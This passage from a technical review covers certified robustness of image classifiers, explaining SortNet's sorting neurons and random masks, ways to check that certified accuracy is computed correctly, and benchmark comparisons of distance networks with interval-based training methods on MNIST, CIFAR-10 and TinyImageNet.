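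A layer of these neurons is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and so is a stack of layers, so half the margin is again a certified radius.

The weights have the same limit as a row of a constrained affine layer, but each weight applies to a rank rather than to a particular input. The neuron therefore avoids the limits on Boolean functions that motivated SortNet. For example, with three nonnegative inputs, v = (0, 0, 0) and w = (0, 1, 0), the neuron outputs the median. A single distance neuron cannot do this because it only takes a maximum.

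### Distance nets and GroupSort as special cases

With w = (1, 0, …, 0), a sorting neuron outputs ‖x − v‖∞, which is the output of an ℓ∞-distance neuron without its bias. Subtracting the bias from the corresponding entry of v in every neuron of the next layer has the same effect as adding it to the output, and the last layer has its own output biases. SortNet can therefore reproduce any ℓ∞-distance net with the same number of layers and neurons.

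A GroupSort network sorts within groups and then applies an affine layer. To reproduce it, SortNet uses no absolute value and takes the rows of the affine layer as its weights w. Large offsets keep the groups apart while a single sort orders the whole vector. Take the groups (0.3, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9), and subtract 10 from both values in the second:

(0.3, 0.8, −9.9, −9.1) → (0.8, 0.3, −9.1, −9.9) → (0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1).

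The first arrow sorts all four values, and the second adds the 10 back. The result is what MaxMin computes. In the network, adding the offsets back shifts each neuron's output by a constant, which the next layer can absorb. The first affine layer of a GroupSort network reads the image unsorted, so SortNet gives every pixel its own offset there to preserve the pixels' order. The inputs must be bounded, because otherwise no offset would be large enough.

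SortNet is more flexible than GroupSort because every neuron has its own v and hence its own order.

### Replacing the sort with random masks

This flexibility is expensive, since a layer with 5,120 neurons has to sort 5,120 separate lists. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by fixing the weights as a geometric series,

w_k = (1 − ρ)·ρ^(k−1),

where ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. The weights add up to 1 − ρ^d, so they satisfy the constraint. For ρ = 0.3 they are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. At ρ = 0, only the largest difference counts and the neuron is a distance neuron. This restricted version still includes every ℓ∞-distance net, but no longer every GroupSort network.

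For these weights, a random maximum has the same average as the weighted sum. Keep each difference with probability 1 − ρ, independently of the others, set the rest to zero, and take the maximum. The k-th largest difference y_k is the maximum exactly when two things happen:

1. The mask keeps y_k, with probability 1 − ρ.
2. The mask removes all k − 1 larger differences, with probability ρ^(k−1).

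The product of these probabilities is w_k, so the expected maximum is w₁y₁ + … + w_d·y_d. If the mask removes everything, the maximum is zero and adds nothing. The absolute value keeps the differences nonnegative. This is necessary because a zero from the mask would exceed a negative value that the mask had kept.

The differences 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 provide a check for ρ = 0.3:

| Maximum after masking | When it occurs | Probability | Contribution to the average |
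|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | the mask keeps 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4200 |
| 0.5 | it removes 0.6 and keeps 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.1050 |
| 0.2 | it removes 0.6 and 0.5 and keeps 0.2 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 | 0.0126 |
| 0 | it removes all three | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 | 0 |

The probabilities add up to 1 and the contributions to 0.5376. The weighted sum, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.063 × 0.2, is also 0.5376.

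The identity holds for one neuron with fixed inputs, but not for a whole network. Suppose the next neuron measures how far this output is from 0.5376. The distance is zero with the exact weighted sum, but averages about 0.087 with random masks, because the output is usually above or below 0.5376. So even on average, the networks sampled during training do not exactly match the network used afterwards. Dropout, a common method that also removes random units during training, has the same mismatch. This mismatch cannot make a certificate wrong, because the certificate comes from the final network.

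### Training and testing with masks

In training, one mask removes the same hidden units for all the neurons in the next layer. Each step therefore trains a different, smaller ℓ∞-distance net. Zhang and colleagues do not mask the image itself, so the first layer still consists of ordinary distance neurons.

Masking also saves time. The program can skip removed units as inputs and as outputs, so at ρ = 0.3 a layer between two masked layers needs 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the operations. Graphics cards work best when many images go through the same calculation, so groups of 32 images share a mask, and a batch of 512 uses 16 masks. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 14.0 seconds, compared with 18.9 for a distance net.

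Averaged over many masks, the k-th largest difference receives the share w_k of the gradient, but nearly all of the gradient still goes to the few largest differences. A neuron has up to 5,120 differences, and at ρ = 0.3 all those beyond the tenth largest together receive about 0.0006% of the gradient. This probably explains why Zhang and colleagues still train with the ℓp relaxation.

After training, the network uses no random masks, and each neuron computes its weighted sum from only the ten largest differences. Omitting the rest causes an error of at most ρ¹⁰ times the largest difference, or about 0.000006 times that difference at ρ = 0.3. Setting the remaining weights to zero cannot increase the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the shortened neuron is still 1-Lipschitz and its certificate needs no correction. Unlike randomized smoothing, SortNet gives a deterministic guarantee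 from one forward pass. Finding the ten largest values takes longer than finding one, and certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 8.0 seconds instead of 1.73.

The batch means come from a different random network at every training step, so Zhang and colleagues compute the means after training by running the final network once over all the training images.

### How much sorting to use

Zhang and colleagues varied ρ from 0 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, for SortNet with and without a head. They trained eight networks for each value and kept all other settings fixed. In all four cases, a middle value of ρ gave the best results. Certified accuracy typically peaked around ρ = 0.3, often more than five points above the result for ρ = 0.

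A larger ρ can weaken signals as they pass through the network, which may explain the decline beyond the peak. A change in one hidden unit changes the next neuron's output by at most 1 − ρ times as much. At ρ = 0.3, a signal that depended on a single unit in each hidden layer would shrink to 0.7⁵, or 17%, of its original size by the output of the six-layer network. The network can avoid this by storing the same value in several units. If k units carry the value, the factor is 1 − ρ^k, which is 0.973 for three units at ρ = 0.3. At ρ = 0.5, it takes five units to reach about the same factor.

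The gain over ρ = 0 depends on the training recipe. These experiments did not use copying layers. With copying layers and the settings of the *Boosting* paper, a distance net does as well as SortNet at 8/255. The following comparison uses medians over eight runs with each network's own recipe:

| ε | Network | Unaltered images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | ℓ∞-distance net | 60.61% | 54.12% |
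| 2/255 | SortNet | 65.83% | 56.22% |
| 2/255 | SortNet with a head | 67.58% | 56.47% |
| 8/255 | ℓ∞-distance net | 54.30% | 40.06% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.45% | 40.08% |
| 8/255 | SortNet with a head | 54.10% | 39.51% |

For SortNet without a head, Zhang and colleagues chose ρ = 0.25 at 2/255 and ρ = 0.15 at 8/255. The smaller value makes the network closer to a distance net. At 2/255, sorting neurons add 2.10 points of certified accuracy and 5.22 points of accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, the differences are far smaller than the variation between runs, since SortNet's certified accuracy ranged from 39.29% to 40.39%.

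SortNet was trained for longer than the distance net, 3,000 epochs compared with 1,300. When Zhang and colleagues cut SortNet's training to 1,800 epochs, which takes about as long as training the distance net, its certified accuracy was 56.05% at 2/255 and 39.81% at 8/255. The advantage at the smaller radius therefore does not come from longer training.

The general SortNet, with learnable weights, has not been tested on these images. Zhang and colleagues chose ρ by hand and left learning it to future work because random masks complicate its gradient.

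### When a head still helps

The SortNet experiments test the head better than the 2021 experiments, because the versions with and without the head use a similar mixture of cross-entropy and clipped hinge loss. With the head, the hinge loss uses the margin from interval bounds.

At 8/255, the head lowers median certified accuracy by 0.57 points and doesn't improve accuracy on unaltered images. At 2/255, it raises certified accuracy by 0.25 points, which could easily be chance, since individual runs with the same architecture differ by up to 0.8 points. The gain of 1.75 points on unaltered images is real, since the worst of the eight networks with a head classified 66.99% correctly and the best without one classified 66.00%. A head is therefore worth its complications at 2/255 if accuracy on unaltered images matters.

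A head appears to matter more when there are many classes. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels, and the usual ε is 1/255. The 2021 distance net with a head classified 21.82% of unaltered test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 16.31%. Zhang and colleagues trained a plain distance net with the combined loss and reached only 12.57% accuracy on unaltered images and 11.04% certified accuracy, even after searching over the threshold and the start and end values of λ. They suspect that this training approach doesn't suit large datasets with many classes. The missing head is another possible cause, because each score in a plain distance net depends on one feature at a time, while a head can combine thousands. The two networks differ in both loss and architecture, so these results don't show how much each difference contributed.

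Zhang and colleagues used a head in all their SortNet models for TinyImageNet. The standard model reached a median of 17.46% certified accuracy and 23.96% accuracy on unaltered images. They also tried a larger model that applies the same sorting neurons to four overlapping 60 × 60 pixel crops and passes all their features to the head. It needs almost four times as many operations but adds hardly any parameters. It raised accuracy on unaltered images to 25.38%, but certified accuracy only to 17.64%.

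## Checking a certified accuracy and comparing it with other methods

Half the margin is a certified radius only if the program runs exactly the network in the proof. Every distance must use p = ∞, nothing inside the network may rescale its values, and ε must refer to the original pixel values. Violating these conditions can make the certified accuracy too high while hardly changing the predictions.

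### Checks on the network and its inputs

Certification has to use p = ∞ because a network with finite p is not 1-Lipschitz, as Zhang and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper. At p = 1000, the Lipschitz constant of the CIFAR-10 network is at most 1.05, so treating it as 1 introduces only a small error, but that error can change a result. For example, a margin of 0.064 would give a certified radius of half that, 0.0320, which is just above 8/255 (0.0314). Dividing by 1.05 lowers the radius to 0.0305, and the certificate fails.

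Normalization inside the network may subtract a constant but not divide by a constant. The constant subtracted must be the stored average from training. If the program uses the mean of the current batch instead, an attacker who controls the whole batch can raise one image's value by ε and lower the mean by almost ε, which nearly doubles the layer's Lipschitz constant. Another error is to compute the margin from scores already multiplied by s, the learned factor in the combined loss. If s is 20, a margin of 0.09 becomes 1.8 and the apparent radius is 0.9. That radius is impossible for a classifier that predicts more than one class, because a perturbation of 0.5 can turn any image grey.

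Many image pipelines divide the inputs by a standard deviation, which changes the effective ε. Suppose a program divides the red, green and blue values by 0.247, 0.243 and 0.262, roughly their standard deviations on CIFAR-10. An attack with ε = 8/255 then changes the network's inputs by up to 0.127, 0.129 and 0.120. The certificate must cover the largest of these changes, so an image needs a margin above 0.258 instead of 0.063. An image with a margin of 0.20 seems to have a radius of 0.100, or 25/255. Multiplying by 0.243 gives the correct radius in pixel values, 0.0243 or 6.2/255, which is too small for a certificate at 8/255. Dividing the inputs is harmless if the program converts ε the same way.

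Comparing the certificates of pairs of test images catches many of these mistakes without examining the code. If a classifier assigns two images to different classes, their certified boxes cannot overlap, so the sum of their radii cannot exceed the L∞ distance between the images. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images form about 50 million pairs, which a graphics card can check quickly. A violation proves that at least one certificate is wrong, but passing the test doesn't prove that every certificate is correct.

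### Checks against attacks and rounding

Certified accuracy must not exceed PGD accuracy for the same network, ε and test images. If it does, either the certificate is wrong or the attack used a larger ε than stated. Comparing image by image is a stricter check, because no attack within the certified radius should succeed on a certified image. A faulty program could certify a few hundred vulnerable images and still report a certified accuracy below PGD accuracy.

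PGD can also overestimate the robustness of a distance net. At p = ∞, each class score has a nonzero gradient for at most one pixel value, so the gradient of a loss over ten scores has at most ten nonzero entries, and each PGD step changes at most ten of the 3,072 values. A high PGD accuracy is therefore less informative for these networks than a low one. An attacker can avoid this sparsity by computing gradients at a finite p and testing the resulting image at p = ∞.

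Rounding matters only for margins very close to the threshold. Suppose no value in the six-layer network exceeds 16. In 32-bit arithmetic, each subtraction has a rounding error of at most 0.0000005, and taking a maximum adds no error. Each layer subtracts the weights and then a mean, for about 12 roundings in total. Because the layers are 1-Lipschitz, earlier errors add up but do not grow, so a score is off by at most 0.000006. A certificate compares two scores at two inputs, the original and the perturbed image, so an allowance of four times this error, about 0.00002, is enough. If the margins of the correctly classified images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, fewer than one of the 10,000 test images falls within the allowance.

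With 16-bit numbers, the same calculation gives an allowance of 0.19, three times the margin needed at 8/255. Anyone who runs the network at this precision therefore needs a new proof.

The stated ε and the choice of run are also worth checking. The 2021 comparison on CIFAR-10 gives the certified accuracy of one older method, PVT, at ε = 0.03, slightly below the 8/255 used for the others. The SortNet paper's main table gives 40.39% at 8/255, the best of eight runs, while the *Boosting* paper reports medians. SortNet's median is 40.08%, so comparing medians reduces its lead over the distance net from 0.33 points to 0.02.

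### Results for the distance networks

The following table gives the published results in percent. "Hinge loss" refers to the 2021 recipe and "combined loss" to the *Boosting* recipe. The SortNet figures come from the main tables of the paper by Zhang and colleagues. ImageNet 64 × 64 is a version of ImageNet with smaller images. It has 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images.

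| Images and ε | Network | Unaltered images | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Distance net, hinge loss | 98.54 | 94.62 | 92.64 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Distance net with a head | 98.56 | 95.05 | 93.09 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Distance net, combined loss | 98.56 | 94.73 | 93.20 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SortNet | 98.46 | 94.64 | 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Distance net, hinge loss | 60.33 | 51.55 | 50.94 |
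| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Distance net with a head | 65.62 | 51.47 | 51.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Distance net, combined loss | 60.61 | 54.28 | 54.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet | 65.96 | 57.03 | 56.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet with a head | 67.72 | 57.83 | 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Distance net, hinge loss | 56.80 | 36.19 | 33.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Distance net with a head | 50.80 | 36.51 | 35.42 |
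| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Distance net, combined loss | 54.30 | 41.84 | 40.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 41.50 | 40.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet with a head | 54.13 | 41.58 | 39.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Distance net, hinge loss | 55.05 | 26.02 | 19.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Distance net, combined loss | 48.50 | 32.73 | 29.04 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Distance net with a head | 21.82 | 18.09 | 16.31 |
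| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Distance net, combined loss | 12.57 | 11.09 | 11.04 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SortNet with a head | 24.17 | 20.57 | 17.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Larger SortNet with a head | 25.69 | 21.57 | 18.18 |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | SortNet with a head | 13.48 | 10.93 | 9.02 |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | Larger SortNet with a head | 14.79 | 11.93 | 9.54 |

PGD used 20 steps for the hinge-loss network at 16/255 and for the 2021 network on TinyImageNet, and 100 steps elsewhere. Every row passes the check against PGD. With the combined loss, the gap between PGD and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 widens from 0.16 points at 2/255 to 1.78 at 8/255 and 3.69 at 16/255. At 2/255, a better proof could therefore raise certified accuracy by at most 0.16 points, and any larger gain would require a different network or better training.

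### The baselines of 2021 and 2022

The papers on distance networks claimed the best results of their time, but they compared their networks with conventional ones from 2018 to 2021, which are now outdated as baselines. CAP used a convex relaxation, which encloses all possible outputs in a region that is easy to bound. CROWN-IBP used interval bounds for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the final scores, and a variant with "loss fusion" needed less computation. COLT combined adversarial training with relaxed bounds and certified the trained network with a slow exact solver. In 2021, Shi and colleagues improved plain IBP with a new initialization and regularization. The table shows certified accuracy in percent, as reported in the *Boosting* paper by Zhang and colleagues and in the SortNet paper.

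| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP (2018) | not given | 53.89 | 21.78 | not given |
| IBP (2018) | 91.79 | 44.79 | 29.19 | 21.88 |
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 92.98 | 53.97 | 33.06 | 23.20 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion (2020) | not given | not given | 33.38 | not given |
| COLT (2020) | 85.7 | 60.5 | 27.5 | not given |
| Improved IBP (2021) | 93.10 | 52.85 | 34.97 | 24.48 |
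| Distance net, combined loss | 93.20 | 54.12 | 40.06 | 29.04 |

The distance net beat the best of these methods by 5.09 percentage points at 8/255 and by 4.56 at 16/255. At 2/255, it was 0.15 points ahead of CROWN-IBP and 6.38 behind COLT. Randomized smoothing with converted L2 certificates showed the opposite pattern, with a certified accuracy of 62.6% at 2/255 but about 25% at 8/255.

### Interval-based training since 2022

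CAP, IBP and CROWN-IBP train on a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. Later methods train on an estimate of that loss that is not a proven bound, then use a slower program to certify the network after training. The estimate is a less reliable training signal, but training on bounds over the full box reduces the network's accuracy too much.

SABR runs a PGD attack to find a damaging image inside the full box, then applies interval bounds only to a small box around that image. If ε is 2/255 and the small box has a tenth of that radius, the intervals start with a half-width of 0.2/255 and stay much narrower through the layers than they would from the full box.

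TAPS splits the network in two, using interval bounds for the lower part and a PGD attack on the resulting box for the upper part. Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small input box.

MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of two losses,

(1 − τ) · (loss under attack) + τ · (loss from interval bounds).

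The true worst-case loss lies between the attack loss and the interval-bound loss, so a weighted average of them would equal it for some weight τ. If the attack loss is 0.6 and the interval-bound loss is 2.6, a weight of 0.1 on the interval-bound loss gives 0.8. Nobody knows the right weight for each image, so researchers choose one value of τ for the whole training set by experiment.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained all these methods with the same seven-layer convolutional network and tuned the settings of each one. They certified the networks with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. It splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately when its initial bounds are too loose to decide an image. The next table compares their results with those of the distance networks. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images followed by certified accuracy, in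 percent.

| Network | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
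| STAPS | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| Distance net, combined loss | 98.56 / 93.20 | 60.61 / 54.12 | 54.30 / 40.06 | 12.57 / 11.04 |
| SortNet | 98.46 / 93.40 | 65.96 / 56.67 | 54.84 / 40.39 | not given |
| SortNet with a head | not given | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.13 / 39.99 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

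On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 7.47 points above the best SortNet. At 8/255, SortNet leads MTL-IBP by 4.98 points. On MNIST, TAPS is 0.55 points ahead of SortNet, and on TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP leads by 9.55 points.

CTBench has no results at 16/255, where the distance net's 29.04% is still the highest figure in these comparisons. The next-best method there dates from 2021 and scores 4.56 points lower. The newer methods improved on it so little at 8/255 that they probably would not close that gap at 16/255, but a direct test would be better evidence.

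Mao and colleagues say they focus on interval-based training because of its "universal advantages over non-IBP-based methods". Their results at 8/255 do not support this if the comparison includes distance networks. All six interval-based methods have certified accuracies at least 4.6 points below that of the distance net trained with the combined loss. That net was already public when the benchmark appeared.

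In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues searched again for better settings and found that most interval-based methods could beat their published results. In their comparison, SABR was generally better for high accuracy on unaltered images and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. They concluded that recent progress was much smaller than earlier papers claimed, especially at larger radii. This fits the figures at 8/255, where certified accuracy rose only from 34.97% with the improved IBP of 2021 to 35.44% in the original MTL-IBP paper.

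### Why the lead depends on the radius

In the *Boosting* paper, Zhang and colleagues say that distance nets suit relatively large perturbations because these make better use of the Lipschitz property. They expect this advantage to matter less at very small ε, while distance nets are still harder to optimize and generalize less well than conventional networks. The later results support the point about optimization and generalization particularly well.

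| ε | Network | Unaltered images | Certified | Certified share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Distance net, combined loss | 60.61% | 54.12% | 89% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 82% |
| 8/255 | Distance net, combined loss | 54.30% | 40.06% | 74% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 65% |

At both radii, the distance net certifies a larger share of its correct predictions than a conventional network does. Its certified accuracy is still lower at 2/255 because it classifies only 60.61% of images correctly, which is below MTL-IBP's certified accuracy. When ε rises from 2/255 to 8/255, ordinary accuracy falls by about 25 points for a conventional network but only six for the distance net. At 8/255, the two are equally accurate on unaltered images, so the distance net's larger certified share gives it the higher certified accuracy.

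SortNet's sorting neurons raise both accuracies at 2/255 without changing the method of proof, so part of the weakness at small radii came from neurons that use only the largest difference. But sorting closed only about a quarter of the gap to MTL-IBP, so there must be other causes.

The pattern also reflects the difficulties of interval bounds. Mao and colleagues note that researchers often criticise IBP because it restricts the network more strongly as the input box grows, and because its error grows exponentially with depth. The newer methods aim to relax this restriction. In CTBench, replacing plain IBP with MTL-IBP raises certified accuracy by 8.42 points at 2/255 but by only 0.13 at 8/255. The distance net therefore still leads at 8/255 partly because other methods have hardly improved there.

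At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network withstands the strongest attack in the benchmark on 36.02% of images, and MN-BaB certifies 35.41%. A perfect verifier could add at most 0.61 points, so the loss must come from training rather than from loose final proofs.

On MNIST, however, the size of ε alone does not predict which method does best. Distance networks are about half a point behind, even though ε = 0.3 is 81% of half the smallest distance between classes, compared with 30% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All methods certify between 93% and 94% of the MNIST images, so the differences between them are small. The explanation by Zhang and colleagues is plausible for CIFAR-10, but it is not a general rule about large and small perturbations.

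For comparison, Mao and colleagues trained the same convolutional network with PGD adversarial training alone. At 8/255, it was correct on 35.93% of images under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. Its robust accuracy can't be higher than that, and the distance net's is at least 40.06%, so the distance net is provably more robust on this test set. EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, reached 42.48% under attack with the same network. At 2/255, both adversarially trained networks reached about 72% under attack, far above every certified result. MN-BaB couldn't certify any of the first ten images for either network within 1,000 seconds per image.

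### How fair the comparison is

The distance networks in the table are fully connected, while their competitors are convolutional. Apart from the random crops and flips, a fully connected network would train equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. This makes the distance networks' lead at 8/255 more impressive and suggests that a suitable architecture might improve their results at 2/255. However, the only convolutional distance network in these papers did slightly worse than the fully connected one.

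Tuning has changed the baselines' certified accuracy more than any difference in architecture has changed that of the distance networks. At 2/255, plain IBP certified 44.79% in the older comparisons, 52.85% with the improvements of 2021, and 55.99% in CTBench. The CTBench figure is higher than the distance net's 54.12%, so the distance net's earlier small lead over IBP at this radius came from a weak baseline. At 8/255, IBP's results also rose, from 29.19% to 34.97% and then 35.28%, but the distance net still leads by almost five points.

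Some of the undertuning came from errors in code. Mao and colleagues found programs that computed batch normalization from only part of a batch, and others that changed the normalization within a single training step. They also found that published settings often led to overfitting, so they strengthened regularization until training and validation accuracy roughly matched. Correcting such problems raised certified accuracy by up to 3.14 points at 2/255, but by no more than 0.46 points over the published results at 8/255.

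Both CTBench and the study by Kaulen and colleagues concern interval-based training, and distance networks have not been tuned as thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the loss weights with a coarse grid search and took most other settings from the 2021 recipe. Changing the loss alone already added several points at 8/255, so there may be more to gain. The current comparison is therefore between well-tuned conventional networks and distance networks that have received less attention since 2022.

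Kaulen and colleagues object more generally to comparing a single setting of each method, because a researcher can usually improve certified accuracy by giving up some ordinary accuracy, or the reverse. In CTBench, for example, CROWN-IBP gained 3.14 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 over its published result but lost 3.92 points on unaltered images, so neither version is better for every purpose.

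They therefore compare Pareto fronts. A setting belongs to the front if no other setting improves one accuracy without lowering the other. They search for these settings with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to predict how untried settings will perform and chooses the next trial accordingly. The settings include the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius and the weights in the loss. Because complete verification is slow, a faster verifier guides the search. They run the search with three random seeds and merge the resulting fronts.

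The published results for CIFAR-10 allow a rough comparison of this kind. At 2/255, MTL-IBP has higher accuracy on unaltered images and higher certified accuracy than every distance network. At 8/255, the distance net trained with the combined loss and a constant λ of 0.1 has 58.99% accuracy on unaltered images and 37.67% certified accuracy, both higher than those of any CTBench network. The leader at each radius therefore doesn't depend on which accuracy matters more. A full front for distance networks would show how far their advantage at 8/255 extends, for instance to settings with more than 60% accuracy on unaltered images.

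### Larger datasets

TinyImageNet results once favored distance networks. In 2021, the distance net with a head certified 16.31% of images at 1/255 and needed 156 million operations per image. The best CROWN-IBP network certified 15.86% and needed 5.22 billion operations, 33 times as many. SortNet later certified 18.18%, but in CTBench even plain IBP certifies 19.82%, and MTL-IBP certifies 27.73%. MTL-IBP also classifies 35.97% of unaltered images correctly, ten points more than the larger SortNet. The small radius and the large number of classes (200) each make the low ordinary accuracy of distance networks a greater disadvantage.

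On ImageNet 64 × 64, SortNet certified 9.54% of images at 1/255, compared with 8.73% for CROWN-IBP and 6.13% for IBP in the same 2022 comparison. The conventional networks classified about 16% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 14.79% for SortNet. CTBench does not include this dataset, but given the results on TinyImageNet, the newer interval-based methods would probably outperform SortNet here too.

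SortNet's clearer advantage on this dataset was speed. The smaller SortNet took 715 seconds per epoch, compared with 16,269 for CROWN-IBP, and had higher certified accuracy. The larger version took 2,192 seconds per epoch, or four days of training on two graphics cards. Zhang and colleagues expect still larger networks to do better. But this increase in size tripled the training time and added 0.52 points of certified accuracy, so catching up through size alone looks likely to take a lot of computation.

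### Training and certification time

Distance networks do not need attacks or interval bounds during training. Zhang and colleagues reported that in the 2021 test on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 19.7 seconds for the distance network, 17.4 for IBP and 112.4 for CROWN-IBP. They measured the times again for the SortNet paper on one RTX 3090 graphics card, using the original code for most methods. The certification times are for the CIFAR-10 test set.

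| Method | Seconds per training epoch | Seconds to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Distance net, combined loss | 18.9 | 1.73 |
| SortNet | 14.0 | 8.00 |
| IBP (2018) | 19.0 | 2.74 |
| Improved IBP (2021) | 70.4 | 4.02 |
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 87.2 | 7.01 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion (2020) | 45.0 | 4.02 |
| CAP (2018) | 659.0 | 7,570 |
| COLT (2020) | 252.0 | about 100,000 |

Time per epoch makes the distance networks look faster to train than they are, because they train for so many epochs. The *Boosting* recipe for CIFAR-10 uses 1,300 epochs at 18.9 seconds each, or 6.8 hours in total. In that time, the improved IBP of 2021 could run for about 350 epochs. SortNet's 3,000 epochs take 11.7 hours. These training times are modest for a single network, but they add up in a search over many settings.

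The distance net has its clearest practical advantage in certification. Brau and colleagues describe a single forward pass as the least computation known to provide a guarantee of this kind. Simple interval bounds take little more computation, but the best interval-based results at 2/255 depend on branch-and-bound. For MTL-IBP at that radius, 328 test images (3.28%) were neither successfully attacked nor certified. If MN-BaB spent 1,000 seconds on each, these images alone would take about 91 hours.

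The forward pass also gives a distance net's certified radius for each image, whereas a complete verifier has to run again for every ε. For example, narrowing a range of 8/255 to 0.1/255 by repeated halving takes seven runs per image.
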